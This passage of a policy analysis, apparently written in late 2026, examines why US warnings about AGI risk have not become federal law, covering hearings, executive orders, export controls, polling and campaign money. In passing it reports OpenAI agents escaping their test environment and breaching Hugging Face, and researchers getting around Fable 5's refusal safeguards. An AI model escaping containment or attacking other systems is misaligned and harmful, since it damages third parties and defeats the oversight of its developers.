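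Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Some had heard from researchers two years earlier. TIME reported that two former OpenAI insiders, Helen Toner and William Saunders, told a Senate hearing on 17 September 2024 that leading companies were serious about building AGI. Toner said many leading figures in the field thought the worst case was human extinction. Saunders said that for long stretches he and hundreds of other employees could have stolen the company's most advanced models. Hawley told the hearing that such witnesses had less of a vested interest than executives in painting a rosy picture, and Blumenthal said AGI was "very far from science fiction".

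The same two senators wrote to OpenAI in September 2026. The testimony may have had a lasting effect on them, or they may have organised the hearing because they were already worried. The hearing led to no federal law in the next two years.

Coxon's warnings did not persuade everyone. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called them a coordinated media operation to frighten the public into accepting regulation. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, called the risks "scary stuff" on television while sharing posts that questioned whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that give money to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. House Speaker Mike Johnson had four days of business left before the election and gave no sign that he would use them for a broad AI bill.

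One senior Democrat, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, largely because it would spare other members' staff from having to learn about AI. The evidence on what private briefings achieve is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that a round of alarming meetings could backfire with some members and that a committee with its own staff might do more good.

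### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The other was that he had seen from the Hugging Face breach what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet by turning hijacked computers into a persistent network, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

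Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help because the law makes some forms of coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

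He also explained why he had changed his mind about timing. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense to him because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, and he thought even one or two more years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him within hours. But two days later, Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Dario Is Right*, a commentator's blog post (Grech, 2026).

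Amodei was in some ways a worse messenger than Coxon. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow down, and was preparing to go public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but he did not want the industry to police itself. Even a sincere warning can serve the interests of the company that gives it, and officials cannot easily tell how much to discount it.

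On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, Amodei and five other executives signed the voluntary White House accord. Its outside auditors resemble a weaker form of the evaluators he proposed, and its promise that models will not hack into other systems clearly reflects the breach. The accord includes neither of his other two steps. By then the breach, the resignation, the essay, a visit by China's leader and an approaching election had all come within about ten weeks, and nobody can confidently say which of them produced the accord. The warnings from insiders probably contributed a lot, because the president had dismissed the whole subject two weeks earlier and now wanted a signing ceremony, though he chose the response that required the least of the government.

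In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which includes proposed principles for legislation. This is a sensible correction, because neither the July letter nor the September essay gave officials a bill to support.

### What followed Einstein's letter

Sanger and Volz call the scientists' letter a deliberate echo of the one Albert Einstein sent to Franklin Roosevelt in 1939. Einstein's letter led to very little at first, though people often remember it as the start of the Manhattan Project.

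On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was working on them. The physicist Leo Szilard had done most of the drafting. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, could not deliver the letter until 11 October, after war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt appointed a committee within days, and its first grant was $6,000 for materials. The work then moved slowly for most of two years.

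In the summer of 1941, a group of British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research office, took their findings to the president that October and got approval for a much larger American effort. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later, and the army took over the project in the summer of 1942, three years after Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt about the bomb.

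Roosevelt learned of the problem from Einstein's letter. The British scientists and Vannevar Bush then gave him a credible plan, and the war created the political support for it. Four months after Einstein signed the letter, it had produced little more than a committee and a few thousand dollars, so by that standard the letter of July 2026 has not yet failed. However, Amodei was warning of serious danger within a year, and on that timetable a three-year delay would be as bad as no response.

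The comparison is also flattering because Einstein and Szilard wanted the government to move faster before an enemy got there first, which is close to the argument Trump now makes about China. Szilard did much worse when he later asked for restraint. In July 1945 he and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making surrender terms public and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. This is only one case, but it is a closer match for people who want the United States to slow down.

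### Voters and the midterms

Public opinion could make the political moment more favourable, and on the surface it already has. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was too fast.

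In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Trump's priorities are almost the reverse of the public's, and 67 percent disapproved of his handling of AI.

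The respondents rated each goal separately, though, so nobody had to say how much economic growth they would give up to keep AI under control, or whether they would still want a slowdown if China refused to join it. Neither party has much of an advantage to protect, either. When the pollsters asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither.

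The Democrats won control of Congress in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories. In exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres.

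Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other nuisances, and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers, so the backlash should not be read as a vote against superintelligence. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. That does not show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people may also take up a cause after their party does.

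Politicians seem to have understood the difference. In the last days before the election recess, Johnson scheduled a vote on a bill about data centres but did not schedule one on frontier models.

The election may still matter for frontier models, because it changes who sets Congress's agenda. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that several bills and drafts are circulating, some of them bipartisan, but that there is no consensus on which ideas could become law. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, is more optimistic than she was a year ago because the public is more engaged and states have begun passing their own laws. If the chances of federal legislation are improving, Congress still lacks a proposal that enough members will support.

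### Hacking and foreign access

Federal officials acted most firmly in 2026 when they feared hacking or foreign access. Two months after Mythos demonstrated its capabilities, the president signed an order centered on AI models' hacking ability. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to pull Anthropic's models from the market. The Commerce Department and the Navy had already blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek on government devices. In early December, Congress held two hearings with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over concern that the Chinese government could have obtained more powerful chips.

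Officials responded to loss of control with letters, hearings, draft bills and a voluntary accord. They acted sooner on hackers and foreign rivals, partly because of what they believe. Trump says he has no concerns about extinction, and Vance dismisses an AI takeover. But officials also had agencies and legal powers ready for hackers and foreign rivals, and nothing comparable for a model that escapes its own developer. Even an administration that feared both dangers equally would have acted sooner on hackers and rivals.

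A demonstration of hacking ability is the surest way to get officials' attention. The Hugging Face breach was both a hack and a loss of control, so advocates can use it to raise the second problem as well. The risk is that officials who remember only the hack will want better defences and tighter limits on who can use the model, neither of which would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment.

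## Why warnings have not become policy

Many opponents of new AI rules have heard the warnings and think they are wrong, or far too uncertain to act on. The best known are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both have the president's attention, but their arguments would need an answer anyway.

### Odds that nobody can measure

In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (September 2026), Huang gave a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and called such predictions "not grounded in science". Sacks conceded in May 2025 that mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were hyping them to a level "there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).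 By September 2026, he was describing the mood as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). A probability can be based on past cases, as with car crashes, or on a tested theory, as with an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters have neither for extinction from AI and must rely on their own judgement. A good record of forecasting elections and wars is little evidence of skill at judging an unprecedented event. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent and the median expert forecaster at about 0.4 percent, and months of discussion barely narrowed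 the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of mass extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". Skeptics are right that nobody can check either number. But Huang's estimate of zero is also a judgement, and a much bolder one, because it leaves no room for error.

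Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a good argument that doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk. He told AP that the companies themselves are telling the government that success has a good chance of ending human life, and he compared carrying on to Russian roulette. If a chemical plant's builders thought it might kill everyone in the city, a regulator would not approve it just because outside experts disagreed about the odds.

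The sceptics have a strong argument against a long halt, which would cause large and certain losses for a benefit that depends on the disputed number. Most of the reporting, testing and whistleblower protection that Winter and Bullock propose would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, so the argument against these measures is weak.

Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun don't think present-day neural networks show that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* If they are right, governments have more time, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so without being superintelligent.

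### Capture, queues and existing law

In October 2025 Sacks also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending a regulator to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Rules can favour large developers because they can afford lawyers and months of testing, which start-ups often can't. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that models would wait in line for approval and that the drug and aviation regulators take years to approve anything.

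After the Democrats won Congress, David Sacks added a political objection. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicts that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until developers dealt with its complaints about "disinformation", and that this would create a surveillance and censorship state.

David Sacks would rather the worried companies slowed themselves down, an argument covered in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has repeated it. The argument has some merit, because a company can hold back a product on its own. OpenAI did so on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Associated Press reported. But a company can hold back only for as long as it stays ahead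 of its competitors.

Regulatory capture is a real danger, and Anthropic's strong market position gives it a motive. Yet the biggest companies don't agree on what they want. Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion in September, more than any other company, and its chief executive opposes new rules. OpenAI's president has paid for a campaign against them. If regulation reliably helped established companies, more of them would presumably be asking for it. Congress could also spare start-ups by applying rules only to the most expensive training runs, although that would miss dangerous models as they became cheaper to build.

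The fear of arbitrary power also has some basis. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics when the Commerce Department forced its models off the market in June. But a Republican administration took that action without a new regulator, and Sacks made the administration's case the next day. A statute with clear criteria and a right to appeal in court would limit officials more than the current arrangement does.

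Huang thinks the law already covers the problem, through product liability and the rules against unauthorised access to computers. "Apply that first," he told CBS News. Liability works reasonably well when a company can pay for the damage, but it deters much less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Hacking law is also hard to apply here, because the main federal statute is aimed at people who break in intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

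Sacks himself fears loss of control. He has said his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a being that is free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein". He directs this criticism at Anthropic in particular. But a government that shared his worry would need to know how companies train their models, which voluntary reports may leave out.

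### Calls to the president

Michael Garcia, the former cybersecurity official who described a fear of getting ahead of Trump, also said that companies take advantage of it. He told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they hear about a policy they dislike, and that the policy then changes or is dropped. He said this discourages officials from developing national security policy that may be badly needed.

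This is one former official's account, and he did not name the executives or the policies, but it is believable because Trump is close to Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back after a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board had said it did not intend to, but it reversed itself within a week. An official drafting a rule that Nvidia would hate could reasonably expect a call. Much of the effect would be invisible, since staff who expect to lose may never draft the rule.

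Access to the president seems to help executives prevent government action more than bring it about, because a president is much easier to persuade to do nothing when he is already inclined that way. The executives who called for a slowdown in September got only a voluntary accord.

Republican leaders in Congress have also waited for Trump. According to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), Johnson largely deferred to the White House after the September warnings and wanted Trump to call the heads of the AI companies to a meeting instead. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, thought several AI bills, including one requiring a kill switch, already had enough support to pass, but the leaders never held the votes that would have tested this. He called the delay "very much a leadership issue".

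### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The fundraising figures below are from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending figures and results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

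| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised by September | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

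Leading the Future's success rate makes it look more effective than it was. It spent most of its money on candidates who already looked likely to win, and most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Its most prominent victory was over Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. Public First did help elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

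The donors also gave far more than these networks spent. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Musk spent more than $445 million. Much of this money had little to do with frontier models, but it makes the donors hard for a party to ignore.

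The industry's political spending did not buy reliable allies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Voters' hostility to the industry probably worries many members of Congress more than its advertising does.

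The money may matter more once Congress is in session, because it helps donors get meetings. Donors who want to block a bill need less from those meetings than its supporters do, because the bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and they only have to stop it once. The Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate, and Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, has said that AI regulation cannot pass there without 60.

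Donors also support the people who write the Democrats' proposals. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, an investigation by The Lever, found that AI-linked donors had given outsized support to members of the party's five-person House commission on AI. But "AI-linked" covers donors with different aims. Leading the Future endorsed co-chair Josh Gottheimer, while co-chair Valerie Foushee got more than $1.6 million from a Public First group, which wants stricter rules.

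### An economy that leans on AI

Even without lobbying, the government would hesitate to slow AI, because doing so could hurt many people financially. The Associated Press reports that investment in data centres and computers has accelerated economic growth and raised share prices, which has encouraged richer Americans to spend more. These gains could reverse. Investors are funding data centres partly because they expect better models, and some would cut back immediately if the government delayed those models. Voters would notice the lost investment within months, but they would not notice an accident that the delay had prevented.

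Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value within days of Huang's resignation in November, close to a fifth of what it had been worth in September. That loss followed a scandal at one company, but a government order to stop training larger models would affect the whole industry. Trump would probably take a market fall caused by such an order personally, since he sees AI as driving the stock market.

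However, people with large investment accounts have benefited most, while the towns that host the data centres put up with the nuisance. Trump has tried to deal with this by getting companies to pay more towards local schools or reduce energy costs. He also warned that data centres would have to go overseas if opposition continued, which makes a town's objection sound like a threat to the national economy.

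### Committees that want the subject for themselves

AI affects the armed forces, employment, trade, research and consumer protection, but a different committee handles each, and none has the authority to take the lead. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, therefore proposed a Senate select committee, a temporary body set up for one subject, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen supported the idea while he was running to lead the Senate Democrats. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not endorse it. Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his Commerce Committee and others "makes no sense".

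Some incoming House committee leaders have been lobbying against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Chairs decide which bills get hearings and often get credit for major laws, so few would give up the most talked-about subject in Washington. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, already lists AI among her legislative priorities. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee as of October. Van Hollen lost the leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said where he stands.

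A select committee would help less than its supporters hope. In the House, such committees can usually investigate and make recommendations, but they have to leave bills to the permanent committees. Schumer tried working around the committees in 2023 by holding nine closed-door forums on AI for senators. A bipartisan group then recommended at least $32 billion in spending over three years, but little followed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the secrecy, which kept the press and public from understanding the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has also stalled repeatedly despite plenty of public attention.

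Democrats also disagree about what AI legislation should do. In June a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft while others in the party pursued a compromise, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would ban superintelligence and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Other Democrats mainly want federal safety reviews, and it would be hard to write a bill that satisfied both groups.

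Congress can move quickly in an emergency, as it did in the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In both cases the damage was already obvious, and much of the response was spending. Legislators who want to restrain AI have to impose costs on a booming industry before most people have been hurt. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment", but with AI the harm might be irreversible by then.

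### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump used those words in Ireland on 13 September. The claim that any slowdown hands the lead to China is probably the most effective political argument against regulation, because it makes caution look like a threat to national security. Sacks uses it against model approval. Even supporters of rules accept part of it. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, has been working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks, and he says guardrails need not harm America's ability to stay ahead. Politicians may find a vote against a rule easier to defend at the next election, because they can simply say that America must win instead of explaining why the rule didn't help China.

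The people who make this argument disagree about how far ahead the United States is. Trump said in September that it was "leading by a lot". In June Sacks put the lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If Trump is right, the country could delay by a few months and stay ahead. Sacks's estimate leaves less room for delay, but a 30-day review before release would still use up at most about a sixth of the lead. It might use up none, because developers can work on the next model while they wait. Sacks would reply that reviews never stay at 30 days. That is a reasonable worry if the regulator has too few staff, and it is a good reason to hire more.

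The argument also assumes that China is running the same race and would keep going if the US slowed down. Huang dislikes new rules as much as Trump does, but he describes China's leaders as people who want their country to prosper, just as Americans do. He isn't a neutral judge, because he would like to sell them more chips. His own case for speed doesn't rely on China. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end*, he said the industry should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else".

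Trump's slogan, like Clayton's case for being first, does not address doubts that the winner could control what it had built. It does answer calls for the United States to stop alone. Irreplaceable, a group that wants the country to do so, started a seven-figure campaign in early December for a halt to all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its supporters need to explain what China would do during the halt. People who only want companies to report their accidents don't need to explain this, since reporting takes very little time, but Trump has used the same argument against guardrails in general.

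### What a new president or Congress could change

Deference to the White House would be the easiest obstacle to remove. If the president wanted rules, officials could draft them without fear, a phone call from an executive would have much less influence, and Congress would no longer face a veto. Trump could change his mind before the next president takes office in January 2029, but Basu thinks consensus on federal regulation is unlikely until about then.

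The incoming Congress can do some things without Trump. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, so from January they can subpoena companies, create a select committee and hold the votes that Johnson didn't. A new House caucus on AI safety, led by two Democrats and a Republican, plans to work out the causes of AI incidents and brief other members quickly. Jeffries and Schumer can settle the committee rivalry if they are willing to offend their own chairs.

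Changing the people in charge would do much less to address the money, the competition with China or the lack of reliable risk estimates. It might not ease the economic pressure against acting either. If investment continues, a president who takes office in 2029 will inherit more data centres and more savings tied to AI companies, and will have to decide whether to risk a stock market fall early in a first term.

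## Powers the executive branch already has over model releases

Trump opposes new rules for AI, yet in June 2026 his administration set up a review of frontier models, made one company withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a launch, all without new legislation from Congress. A president who feared AGI could probably repeat most of these steps, but some relied on legal powers and others on companies' reluctance to fight the government.

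### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about cyber defence. Only Section 3 deals with the release of frontier models, and it takes up less than a page of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section gave three bodies 60 days to set up a review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks.

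Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian regulator. The choice makes sense because the NSA knows a lot about hacking. But the threshold is classified, so a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies.

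Under the second part of the section, a developer can ask the government during development whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also jointly choose trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so they can find and fix their own weaknesses.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though people often describe it as a waiting period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else does. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

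Under the third part, nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Agencies keep the powers they have under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves those powers. The order gives nobody a right to sue the government for breaking it.

A company can therefore ignore the process without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. The 30 days depend on a planned release, so the order also leaves out any model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one.

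### A framework the public cannot read

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then decided to show the details only to participating companies. Outsiders have learned about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art".

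Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are therefore exempt. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the leading American companies this at a meeting on 4 August. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled Chinese developers to take part anyway. But the exemption also covers American developers, which is odd because published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a company that sells access to its model can withdraw it and still faces a review.

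Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for the documents on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examines the index that came with the refusal. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records, almost all emails, were sent to tell AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before release. The government says it derived those names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose their own customers and officials approve them. The earliest of the 28 is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework existed. When asked for the scheme's legal authority, the government cited a draft of an executive order from May, which it is also withholding.

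Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking benchmark would help developers train their models to the test and might give hackers ideas. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares this to encryption, where export rules have for decades stated the key lengths that bring a product under control, while the government's methods for assessing products stayed classified. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

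### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its new model in June. Mythos 5 went only to approved organisations. Fable 5, the public version, came from the same base model, but Anthropic had retrained it to refuse offensive hacking tasks. The security expert Alex Stamos explains in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) that Anthropic had also put a simpler program in front of Fable to read each request and block the malicious ones.

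Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards, and senior officials heard about it. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires a named company to get a licence for something other companies may still do without one. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, because export controls also cover foreign nationals inside the country.

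The letter did not prohibit Americans from using the models. But Anthropic said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

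The lawyers found the action new in three ways. The department had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Finally, the department had used a rule about the spy services of particular countries to restrict all foreigners. But the lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

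An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond what the statute allows. But the controls were short-lived, so a court is less likely to rule on that argument.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, with additional safeguards. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and keep Mythos 5 limited to approved American organisations. The government and Anthropic negotiated all of this in private.

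Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, it announced that it would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July.

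The government seems to have used no legal power over OpenAI. It made a request, and OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

### Licensing by another name

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that officials now set the standard, decide who gets a model early and tell companies when they may release it to everyone. He considers the framework voluntary "in name only" because companies have seen what can happen to one that displeases the government. The questions he raised in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), for the legal publication Lawfare, include which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents companies from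 sharing models with foreign governments.

People with quite different politics agree with him on this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, says the order was really establishing involuntary preapproval, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. That description seems accurate for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have government contracts, foreign staff and a great deal to lose. It is less clearly accurate for a company with less at stake.

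There is a reasonable case that the intervention worked. Officials heard about a flaw in a powerful hacking model and had it taken offline the same day, which ordinary regulation could not have achieved. The disruption was modest, since the models returned within three weeks with better safeguards and a promise of cooperation. The next company came to the government before its launch. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

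Critics mostly object to how officials made the decision. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without a visible standard. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so it was easy to suspect a grudge. The sudden loss of service also alarmed other countries. At the G7 summit that month, France's President Macron warned that a government able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage American AI companies as well as their foreign customers.

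The critics' best argument is that attackers could use other models instead. In an open letter organised by Stamos, more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders said that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. Anthropic said that other models already on sale could do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. If so, the shutdown deprived defenders of a useful tool and did little to hinder attackers. Officials have published nothing that would settle the question, so there is no good evidence that the shutdown made anyone safer.

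### What the statutes allow

The Export Control Reform Act is the most useful of the existing laws. It lets the Commerce Department restrict technology exports for national security reasons, and officials can act by letter without first proposing a rule. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The act also exempts these decisions from most of the law companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions, so a developer would have to argue that the department had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

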